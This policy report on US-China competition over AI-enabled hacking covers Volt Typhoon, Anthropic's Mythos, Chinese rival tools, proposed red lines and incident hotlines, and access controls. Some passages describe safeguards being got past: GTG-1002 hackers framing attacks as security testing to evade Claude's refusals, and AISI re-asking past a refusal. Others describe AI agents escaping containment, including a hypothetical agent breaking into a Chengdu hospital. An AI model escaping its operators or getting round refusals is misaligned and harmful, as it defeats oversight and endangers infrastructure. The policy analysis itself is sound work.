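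At the end of 2023, American authorities broke up a network of hijacked routers that the group used, but the group already had a replacement. *Silent Train* (2026), a study by Black Lotus Labs, the security research team of the American telecommunications company Lumen, traces the new network from November 2023. For each operation, the hackers took over a fresh set of routers and other devices and passed their traffic through them to hide its origin. They then broke into systems that administrators use to manage many machines at once, so one break-in could give them access to a whole organisation and sometimes its customers. Afterwards they removed their traces. McLaughlin's *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that the traffic could pass through as many as six devices or virtual networks and that the group never used the same path twice.

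Over three years Lumen notified hundreds of victims, and the resulting investigations uncovered at least four zero-days. Hawaii, California and Texas were the most frequent targets. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the intrusions also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

The choice of targets supports the American interpretation, though not conclusively. A water utility holds far fewer secrets that an intelligence service would want than a defence contractor or telephone company does, and the concentration on Hawaii makes military sense if the aim is to slow an American response to a war over Taiwan. The accusations concern access and its possible purpose, and don't include a blackout or any other disruption that the group has caused. Lumen sells security services and so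 has a commercial interest in the threat, but its claims about traffic on its own network are more than speculation.

Beijing denies any link to Volt Typhoon. In 2024 China's computer virus response centre claimed that it was a criminal ransomware group and that American agencies had invented its connection to the Chinese state to win bigger budgets. Years of hidden access would be unusual for a ransomware group, which normally makes itself known and demands money. The denial became harder to accept in April 2025, when The Wall Street Journal reported on a private meeting in Geneva the previous December. According to the report, American participants understood a Chinese official's ambiguous remark as an indirect admission that the intrusions were connected to American support for Taiwan. The account relies on unnamed sources, and China has never confirmed it.

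Volt Typhoon's success depends on patience and concealment, and Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was barely better at concealment than its predecessor. AI may help in other ways. According to Blaze Media, Google reported that a hacking group linked to China ran AI tools inside the networks it had broken into. The tools used the victims' computers and credentials, which reduced the outside traffic that might have given the group away.

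### Mythos and the fear of "one-way transparency"

Mythos exposed China to some of the vulnerability that Chinese hackers had allegedly created for American utilities. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* writes that Chinese officials asked for access to the model but did not get it, and that Beijing's official reaction was muted. Much of the alarm expressed publicly came from the security industry. The same contributor says that Chinese contractors openly admitted they had nothing comparable to counter attacks by AI agents.

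The most outspoken was Zhou Hongyi, founder of 360 Security Technology, a large Chinese cybersecurity company. At a conference in Beijing in June 2026, he presented two products, Tulongfeng and Yitianzhen. Quartz (2026) describes the first as a tool that searches software for flaws and the second as one that automates defence. Zhou said that such a powerful weapon "cannot be held only by others". He particularly feared "one-way transparency", as OODA Loop's *China’s Mythos Moment* translates it, in which Americans could use Mythos to find flaws in Chinese systems but China could not do the same to American ones.

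He compared Mythos to a nuclear weapon and argued that China needed an equivalent deterrent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*. The worry about unequal knowledge is sound, because the country that finds a flaw first can repair its own systems and exploit the other's. The nuclear comparison is weaker, because a state can display a missile and still use it, but revealing a zero-day to frighten a rival lets the rival repair the flaw.

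Zhou is a businessman speaking for himself about a product he sells, though OODA Loop presents his remarks as the thinking of Chinese officials. ThreatCluster's *China's Qihoo 360 Launches AI Models to Compete with US Cybersecurity Tools* (2026), an automated digest of news coverage, reports that 360 counted 3,432 flaws, that the Chinese government confirmed 105 of them, and that Zhou conceded a gap of 20 to 30 percent behind American models. The Decoder notes that nobody can verify the claims without independent tests. Even if the government did confirm 105 flaws, that is about 3 percent of the total, and the figures don't show whether it rejected the others or never checked them. The confirmation suggests that officials received details of some of the flaws, but nothing public shows what they did with them.

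360 has restricted its flaw-finding tool much as Anthropic restricted Mythos. Gartner analysts say that only selected domestic partners can use 360's tool. Chen, Zhao and Yu (2026), in *第一时间解读:360公司推出针对Claude Mythos的回应性产品*, warn that other companies in China can therefore use neither the American tool nor the Chinese one.

### Whether any Chinese rule covers AI agents in cyber operations

China regulates commercial AI much more heavily than the United States does. Remler describes a central registry of AI products offered to the public, mandatory security assessments before release, and government access to training data and model parameters. He sees these rules mainly as instruments of political control, and they do not restrict the state's own hackers.

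Chinese legal scholars have gone further than the official position papers. ChinaFile describes a model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that would require providers of AI agents to let users withdraw an agent's permissions and shut it down. Users would have to "exercise reasonable control" over their agents. In a cyber operation, such a duty would require the officer who launched an agent to be able to stop it. But the text is a proposal, and it covers companies and their customers. Scholars' drafts have shaped Chinese legislation before, including the 2021 personal data law, but even if this one became law, it would not necessarily apply to intelligence agencies.

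None of the official papers discussed here sets a rule for AI agents in offensive cyber operations. The 2021 paper on human control deals with weapon systems, and the July 2026 paper mentions neither agents nor espionage. China's armed forces and intelligence services may have secret internal instructions, so outsiders do not know whether an officer must approve each exploit, must review only the results, or has no duty to check.

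When foreign governments raise the use of AI in cyber operations, China calls for UN rules. In November 2026 Britain's NCSC predicted that China was "highly likely" to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokeswoman called the prediction an attempt to suppress China's AI development. She said that the UN should write new rules for cyber risks from AI, but proposed no limit that China would adopt in the meantime.

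### The charge that words and operations diverge

Critics argue that Beijing uses diplomacy to restrain other countries while its own hackers keep operating. If the accusations about Volt Typhoon are right, Chinese operators spent years inside the kinds of systems that China's diplomats list as off limits. In the GTG-1002 case, AI did much of the work, although the attribution to the Chinese state is Anthropic's.

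China replies that Washington does the same and is in no position to complain. The day after the QTFY seizures, the foreign ministry's spokesman Lin Jian dismissed the American statement as lacking evidence and called the United States the world's largest "hacking empire". *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reports Lin's main example, the National Time Service Center, which keeps the official time that China's telephone networks and other infrastructure rely on. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security announced that the NSA had infiltrated the centre. Lin said the Americans had been preparing the means for large-scale disruption, the same accusation Washington makes about Volt Typhoon.

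Feng's article also quotes an unnamed expert who says that a group called NightEagle has targeted Chinese chip, quantum and AI organisations since 2023, and stole email from one victim for nearly a year. 360 told the newspaper that foreign intrusions are becoming more automated. Neither source is neutral, since Global Times belongs to the Communist Party's newspaper group and 360 sells protection against such attacks. But the general claim that the NSA breaks into Chinese networks is easy to believe, because documents from Edward Snowden, published in 2014, described the agency breaking into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

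American allegations about Chinese groups come with court affidavits, sanctions and technical findings from several private companies, and other specialists can check some of those findings. China's published evidence about the time centre comes mainly from an intelligence service that is itself a party to the dispute. The claim about planned disruption is therefore harder to assess, though it could still be true. The American government seldom confirms or denies such operations.

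If every detail of Lin's reply is true, each country has hackers inside systems the other depends on, but the reply does not rebut the evidence about Volt Typhoon. Washington could be accused of a double standard, since it condemns intrusions of a kind that its own agencies probably carry out. Beijing's 2021 paper opposes the theft of infrastructure data by any state, and Beijing could offer that sentence to Washington as a mutual commitment. It would then have to explain how the United States could tell whether Volt Typhoon had stopped, and the ministry's 2026 paper contains no proposal for checking compliance.

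## The case for narrow limits between rivals

Some researchers in both countries think Washington and Beijing could agree on a few limits without settling their wider quarrel. They don't expect either government to give up cyber espionage or cap the power of its AI models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The narrower proposals are for red lines (acts both governments would promise not to commit) and procedures for dealing with accidents.

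In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue discuss what their governments could do. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, responds to Sisson by explaining why broad limits are hard. Offensive cyber tools can sit in civilian as well as military networks, and an observer can't easily tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't. A government open enough to prove its compliance might also expose its weaknesses to spies. While verifiable agreements remain out of reach, Kahl recommends "no-regrets" measures, such as shared definitions and agreed procedures.

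### Red lines around infrastructure

Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, propose that states bar autonomous attacks on power, water, hospitals and nuclear facilities. Their Foreign Affairs article, excerpted by QOSHE as *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (2026), explains that human hackers have had to stay hidden while weighing the value of their access against the risk of exposure, which restrained even aggressive states. Unsupervised AI agents, by contrast, could lie dormant in many industries at once, then delete enough data to halt much of an economy. They could also escape their operators' control.

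An attacker has selfish reasons to accept such a rule. The article cites NotPetya, destructive software attributed to Russia that struck Ukraine in 2017, spread around the world and paralysed companies in Russia too. NotPetya did not use AI, so it isn't evidence of how often AI agents would run out of control, but it does give governments a reason to fear their own weapons. Rosen and Kraprayoon don't rely on promises alone. IAPS's *In Foreign Affairs* lists technical defences and stronger government institutions alongside new norms.

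Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* includes two of the proposals, one by Melanie Sisson and one by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Sisson would let only humans initiate AI-enabled cyber attacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because the two governments could otherwise use the phrase for different degrees of autonomy. Kahl's proposal is stricter on nuclear command systems, because it would bar each country from using AI to interfere with the other's, even on a person's orders.

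A ban on autonomous attacks is much narrower than a ban on attacks. If an officer orders an AI agent to shut down a city's waterworks, a person has started the attack, so the order could satisfy Sisson's rule, but it would break a rule that put waterworks off limits. If an agent on a spying mission shut down the waterworks on its own, it would break both rules. Neither rule would clearly stop an intruder who gains access and waits, so most of what American agencies accuse Volt Typhoon of doing could continue. This makes the limits easier for governments to accept but less useful to the engineers at the waterworks.

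Human control also needs a strict definition. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns in his reply to Sisson that people in many supposedly supervised systems only give formal approval and have little chance to intervene. A workable definition would have to specify what an officer must know before approving an operation, such as which machines the agent will change and who depends on them.

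### A catch-up period for defenders

A different kind of limit would apply when AI capabilities suddenly improve. *Before parity*, a China Books Review essay written the month before the May 2026 Beijing summit, argues that the United States should use its temporary lead to set rules it will want China to follow later. Washington would reaffirm its red lines against Chinese targeting of civilian infrastructure and promise to avoid such targeting itself. Whenever a new model crossed a defined threshold above the existing state of the art, both sides would observe a "defensive catch-up period". Beijing would promise the same restraint if a Chinese model overtook the American ones.

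The essay leaves the length and terms of this period open. For example, a laboratory whose model found serious flaws in every major web browser might give the browsers' makers 90 days of exclusive access to repair them before a wider release. Anthropic voluntarily did something similar when it restricted Mythos to selected organisations, and the essay would make this a mutual obligation. It also suggests that, in return for Chinese restraint, Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos to test the code of a negotiated list of important Chinese firms, with a cap on the firms' use of the model.

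The proposal does not settle whether intelligence agencies would have to wait too. If the NSA could search for flaws with a new model while Chinese hospitals were still waiting for repairs, Beijing would see the catch-up period as a head start for American spies. The essay also reports that Anthropic's founder expected Chinese and open-source developers to match Mythos within six to twelve months, so a long delay could end after the dangerous capability had spread. AISI's short doubling times suggest that another model might cross the threshold before defenders had dealt with the last one.

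The essay itself expresses doubt about how much China would agree to. It expects no credible conversation on controlling such models until Beijing has comparable capabilities, and it would make deeper cooperation depend on measurable changes in Chinese cyber conduct. A promise exchanged before China has those capabilities could still set a precedent, but the immediate burden would fall mainly on American laboratories, so China's acceptance would reveal little about its willingness to hold back.

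The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels but opposes enforceable limits on American companies, because other countries could use the limits to close the gap. The institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, warns that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention both began with talks. Japan later abandoned the naval treaty, and the Soviet Union secretly violated the weapons convention. The institute's objection is serious for the catch-up period, which would delay commercial releases, but much weaker for a rule that a person must order any attack on a power grid.

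### Preparing for the crisis that rules fail to prevent

Sisson separates governance, which makes crises involving military AI less likely, from preparedness, which reduces the damage when one happens. She divides such a crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. In the example of the agent that stops a port's cranes, the response would be the affected government's decision whether to retaliate. A red line addresses the decision to use the agent, while a warning might still influence the response.

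She concedes that there is no accepted way to estimate how likely such crises are. Governments could instead rank them by the number of scenarios they can foresee, or by how soon a capability will be ready for military use. Both methods would miss some surprises, but negotiators could at least use a shared ranking to decide where to begin.

Kahl proposes more practical steps: a common list of failures and incidents, agreed definitions of accidental and intentional disruption, and standard procedures for when military AI has unintended effects. He also wants both sides to promise not to fake official messages with AI and to agree on ways to check voices and texts. Without such checks, a criminal with a cloned voice could pose as an American general during a crisis.

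These arrangements work better between people who already know each other. As the September summit ended, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published *Before the first AI crisis*, in which Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) called for "a habit of talking". Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose doing this through a standing dialogue to define risks, share information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Its subgroups would include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety* recommends starting with information that each side loses little by sharing and building up to political cooperation.

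### How an incident channel would have to work

People often cite the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1987, as a model for the incident channel. Its American and Russian successors can exchange short, standardised messages about arms control at any hour. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, sees a difficulty in copying it, because a government knows about its own missiles, while it is private companies that know what most advanced AI agents are doing.

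Both governments would therefore first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, as Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA in October 2026. Al-Sayed notes that American oversight still depends largely on voluntary cooperation, and that some recent break-ins became public only because the companies reported them. She also fears that a channel between governments would draw attention away from developers' responsibility for their failures. A domestic reporting law could address both problems if it penalised companies that failed to report.

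The two sides would then need to agree on which incidents to report to each other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. That threshold would alert officials early but could overwhelm them with reports of minor intrusions. Chan's focus on serious physical or economic harm would produce fewer reports, but an agent might spend weeks in a hospital's network before it caused enough harm to require one. A compromise could require prompt notice of any unauthorised access to the systems of hospitals, power companies or similar organisations, and of other intrusions only if they caused damage.

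The reports must go to people who can understand them. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, who could work within existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. These staff would need to be on duty at all hours and able to ask a company for its logs without waiting for approval from a court or a minister.

A first message could be short. Jiang suggests that it could call an unusual AI operation accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. To help the victim, it should also give the time, the affected network addresses, the changes the agent made and whether the agent has stopped. The Tom's Hardware article *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes a broader idea from the talks before the September summit, in which each government would also warn of rogue agents it detected anywhere in the world. Such warnings would be harder to provide because they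 could reveal how a government had detected the agent.

Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Companies will not want to hand over a model's parameters, and agencies will not want to reveal an undisclosed flaw. The two governments could agree that a message can be limited to what the victim needs to find and remove the agent, and that the recipient must not use the information for its own intrusions. The recipient could easily break the second rule, so each sender would still have to assume that its rival's spies will read whatever it sends.

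Most reports should stay with technical staff, but Sisson told VOA that both countries' leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or comparable infrastructure. That requires a list of officials to contact at any hour and a rule on when to contact them, because an engineer who first has to persuade three superiors may delay the warning by hours.

### A hypothetical accident in a Chinese hospital

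In a hypothetical case, an American company tests an agent's hacking skills in what its staff believe is a closed simulation. A configuration error leaves a path to the internet, and the agent escapes, much as real agents have escaped from tests. The agent enters a hospital network in Chengdu and changes the passwords on a server, which stops the hospital's scanners.

| Time | Who knows what | What Washington could safely say | Why Beijing might disbelieve it |
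|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The company's logs record the intrusion, but nobody has read them. The hospital sees only that its scanners have failed. | Nothing, because no official knows | There is no message yet |
| Hour 5 | Hospital engineers find commands coming from American cloud servers. The company still hasn't noticed. | Nothing | Spies also rent commercial servers, so investigators suspect the NSA |
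| Hour 9 | The company discovers the escape and stops the agent, but doesn't know everything it touched. | Nothing until the company reports | The delay may later look like time spent preparing a story |
| Hour 12 | A duty officer in Washington has the company's account but not the hospital's records. | The time, the addresses, and that a company has reported an accident and stopped its agent | An intelligence agency could use the same explanation as cover |
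| Hour 20 | Each government has part of the evidence. | Log extracts about the hospital, and instructions for restoring the server | American officials chose the extracts and could have altered them |
| Hour 30 | Both leaders know that Washington blames a company. | That no agency ordered the intrusion, if officials have checked | Washington cannot prove that no secret order exists |

The message sent at hour 12 would be much more persuasive at hour 4, before the hospital found the intruder. It would then give Beijing information that it didn't have and that a secret attacker would normally hide. After the discovery, the same message sounds like an excuse. Requiring companies to report quickly might therefore do more for the channel's credibility than improving the telephone line.

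Details in the American message would also help, because hospital engineers could compare the addresses and commands it lists with their own records. A match would confirm what the agent did, though not why. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that after an incident like this it was "unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other" that an attack was not under way. Whether outside evidence could ever verify this is an open question.

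Secrecy could interfere with the warning at hour 20. Suppose the agent entered through a zero-day that the NSA also uses. The NSA would lose a way into other Chinese networks if the warning told the hospital how to close the hole. Leaving that out would make the warning incomplete, and it would look suspicious if Chinese engineers found the hole themselves. Or suppose that NSA operators were already in the same network. An honest message about the company's agent would lead Chinese investigators to search the network, and they might find the operators. The American duty officer may not even have clearance to know about such an operation, so an intelligence official would have to review the message, which would take more time.

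### What worked at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed one another so closely that they sometimes collided, and pilots flew mock attacks over the other side's ships. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations and signal their intentions, and banned them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other navy's ships. Naval attachés exchanged information about incidents, and officers from both navies met every year to review them. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side could have.

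John Lehman, then the US Navy Secretary, said in 1985 that such incidents had become much less frequent since the 1960s and early 1970s. Better relations in the early 1970s may explain part of the improvement, but the navies kept using the agreement after relations soured at the end of the decade. The agreement also appeals to people in both the United States and China. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) notes that an American commission on AI proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems, while Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, cited the 1972 agreement as a model for managing competition between the two countries.

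Cyberspace lacks several conditions that helped the navies. A captain could usually see which ship had come too close and could photograph it for the next annual meeting, but the engineers in Chengdu see commands from a rented server, which doesn't show who sent them. Warships also had a right to sail on the high seas, so an admiral could discuss a near-collision without admitting to trespass, while a spy agency would have to admit to it. The agreement is therefore a better guide for companies' accidents than for secret operations.

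The navies also controlled the ships whose conduct they were negotiating, whereas no single American or Chinese official controls all the companies, contractors and agencies that run AI agents. A collision could drown sailors on both sides, which gave their commanders a shared interest in caution that someone operating an agent from an office does not have.

The United States and China have their own maritime arrangement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, which provides for regular safety talks between their armed forces. Godek and Elmgren take it as their model and argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. The agreement's history only partly supports their argument. It didn't prevent a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane from colliding near Hainan in 2001. China also cancelled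 the talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. A channel for AI incidents could be suspended in the same way, just as relations became dangerous.

### Whether anyone would answer, or tell the truth

Critics of hotlines cite February 2023, when Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University thinks nobody in China's hierarchy wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has chosen a response, which "may take days if not longer", according to The Straits Times. In the hospital case, days of silence could leave Washington wondering whether Beijing had accepted the explanation or was preparing to retaliate.

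Ruhl replies that unanswered calls are a reason to practise using such lines more often. He cites a call that apparently worked in 2020. American officials had learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, reportedly used the defence line to reassure his counterpart. Ruhl admits that hotlines are hard to assess because most crisis messages are secret. Still, an AI warning could help even without a reply. If it contained the right addresses and repair instructions, and leaders had authorised their technicians in advance to act on foreign warnings, the technicians could restore the scanners while the leaders decided what to say.

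Deception is harder to guard against. A government planning an attack could report an "accident" to make its rival hesitate. The rival doesn't have to trust the message, and the channel's rules could state that a warning never obliges the recipient to stop defending its networks. Lying is also risky, because the victim can check a detailed report against its own records, and a government caught lying would not be believed when it next sent a genuine warning. That risk would probably restrain a government that expected to need the channel again, but it would have little effect on one about to start a war over Taiwan, because a few hours of American hesitation might be worth more to it than its credibility.

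## The case for controlling access to the most capable models

Red lines and incident channels depend on what governments are willing to admit. Supporters of access control would rather work through the few companies that build frontier models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see what customers ask for, refuse some requests and close accounts without a rival government's consent. Anthropic, for example, closed the accounts of the group behind GTG-1002.

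*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for Carnegie Europe, considers controls on the services an agent needs besides its model. These include cloud computing, outside tools and often hosting and payment services, and any of their suppliers could cut off a hostile user. The paper calls for oversight of who gets high-risk access, how suppliers spot suspicious use, and what legal authority allows them to act on it.

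But Csernatoni and Pawlak doubt that AI developers can do this job alone. Anthropic had trained Claude to decline harmful requests, but the GTG-1002 hackers got around that by presenting their work as legitimate security testing. Account monitoring detected the group, but only after it had broken into several targets.

### Restricted release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, it instead gave access to about 50 organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia.

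On 2 June Anthropic added to Project Glasswing about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet security requirements before it could use the model.

Controlling access is meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic feared that other companies would soon release comparable models without safeguards. If a bank's software supplier repairs a flaw before then, those models can't help anyone exploit it. Anthropic also admitted that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

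However, restricted release leaves out most defenders. Anthropic itself thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had reached about 200 organisations by June.

### Vetted users

OpenAI prefers to approve more people and give them different levels of access. It told Nextgov/FCW that it disagreed with restricting advanced capabilities to a very small group of partners (*OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders*, 2026). Under its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI checks who applicants are and then relaxes the filters that block cyber requests.

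OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a publicly known flaw. A defender might want a working exploit to check whether a fix worked.

| Level of access | Will it write the exploit? | Will it run the exploit on a live system? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards | No, but it offers safer help, such as a version scanner | No |
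| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Yes, for verified defenders | No, but it suggests ways to check systems the user owns |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Yes | Yes, for authorised testing |

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more skilled than the ordinary model. The safeguards therefore depend on knowing who the user is. OpenAI requires approved users to protect their accounts against phishing, because anyone who stole an account would get the same permissions. Even for users with Trusted Access, the filters still block stealing credentials, hiding in a network, keeping access to it and breaking into other people's systems. An intelligence service would need to do all of these for pre-positioning.

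Vetting a person is easier than vetting a target. A tester with a genuine contract at one hospital could use the model against another. OpenAI says it will widen access as it gets better at confirming who the user is, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. In June it also began letting approved security firms build GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access into services for their own customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). This gives more defenders access, but OpenAI presumably has to rely on those firms to know their customers. A foreign intelligence service with a convincing front company could try to get access from OpenAI directly or through one of those firms.

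### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Access control is harder when the customer is the company's own government. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded unrestricted military access to Claude and threatened to end a $200 million contract if Anthropic refused. The Pentagon wanted the model for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic objected to two uses, domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

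These red lines did not cover offensive cyber operations. If an American agency used Claude to break into a Chinese power company, it would not be conducting domestic surveillance or, in the usual sense, attacking with a lethal weapon. The National Security Agency's reported work on Mythos would therefore be compatible with both red lines.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gives a longer list of refusals. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Even that list doesn't include cyber operations. In May he had called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling, because of the model's ability to find and patch flaws.

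On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The government normally reserves this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The designation lets the Pentagon stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic lost a customer by refusing, but the Pentagon still had a frontier model because OpenAI had won a military contract within hours of the ban on Anthropic.

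The courts have split over the two designations. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck one down, as Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. She found that the Pentagon had wanted to make a public example of the company, violating its right to free speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

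The appeals judges asked only whether the Pentagon's concern was reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission. The majority concluded that the law did not require the government to show that Anthropic meant harm.

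An army has good reason to worry that a tool might stop working during an operation. It can also argue that an elected government, rather than a company, should decide which lawful operations to conduct. But the ruling treats a company's ability to refuse, which is the main attraction of access control, as a security risk. In a brief filed on 20 October, 17 former national security officials warned that no company could keep its safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to such a designation.

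Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Michael said on CNBC the same day that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk. Meanwhile, contractors that rely on Anthropic's models for government work face legal risk and disruption, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026).

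The designation has not crippled Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A smaller laboratory might not have been able to risk refusing. Chinese companies are probably even less able to refuse, if Remler is right that the law obliges them to assist the intelligence services.

### Government control over foreign access

In June 2026 the American government issued an export-control directive requiring Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that this effectively disabled the models for every customer. The directive was still in force when their paper appeared on 6 July.

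A single order to one company cut off every foreign user of those models, with no negotiation and no need to prove wrongdoing. This is strong evidence that access controls can keep such models from foreign hackers. But the order also cut off foreign defenders. A Spanish firm using one of the models to check hospital software, for example, would have had to stop even if it had just found a serious flaw.

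Csernatoni and Pawlak conclude that European organisations can't treat an American company's safeguards as a stable substitute for their own, because the US government can change the terms of access. They recommend that organisations using AI agents limit what the agents may do, log their actions, and be able to suspend them. These measures would help a hospital control its own agent but would not restrain a foreign intelligence service running its own model.

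The White House accord of September 2026 does little to settle who should control access. Because it is voluntary, it creates no legal duty to hold back a dangerous model and gives no legal protection to a company that refuses a government customer.

### How long the head start lasts

Access control works only while the restricted models are clearly better than those anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The gap was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

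AISI tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the seven-month estimate weaker evidence because it has few such networks to test models on.

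Open models are also cheap and rarely refuse. A long run on a cyber range cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, and AISI got past this by asking again.

The estimate of four to seven months doesn't apply directly to Mythos, because AISI matched the Chinese models with American ones that came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both made unusually large advances. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those advances. British and American government testers later examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive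 cyber tasks. The head start from Mythos may therefore last longer than seven months.

A rival could shorten the delay that access controls create by stealing a closed model's parameters and running it on its own computers. Limiting which customers can use a model does not stop a thief from copying its files from the laboratory's servers, so access control also depends on how well laboratories defend themselves.

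A developer can copy a rival model's abilities without a break-in by asking the model many questions and training its own model on the answers, a method known as distillation. The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind on cyber tasks. One plausible reason is that American companies block many cyber requests, so a copier gets few good answers to train on. If so, refusing these requests slows the spread of cyber skills as well as their immediate misuse. The protection would be weaker if a copier obtained an account with relaxed filters.

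### How many flaws defenders have repaired

Supporters reply that even a few months are valuable if defenders use them to repair their systems. For the same reason, AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Project Glasswing provides some evidence on how well defenders have used that time.

Anthropic's partners found their first 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Some companies also repaired flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. There is no comparable public total for how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws have been repaired.

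The figures for open-source software are more complete. A message on the security mailing list Openwall (2026) recorded Anthropic's counts for 22 May, and Anthropic's (2026) dashboard gives those for 2 November. The counts cover flaws of every severity that Mythos Preview and other Claude models found.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
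| Flaws with a known repair | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a known repair | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws without a known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, the backlog tripled even though the share of repaired flaws doubled. Projects repaired about three flaws a day over that period. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

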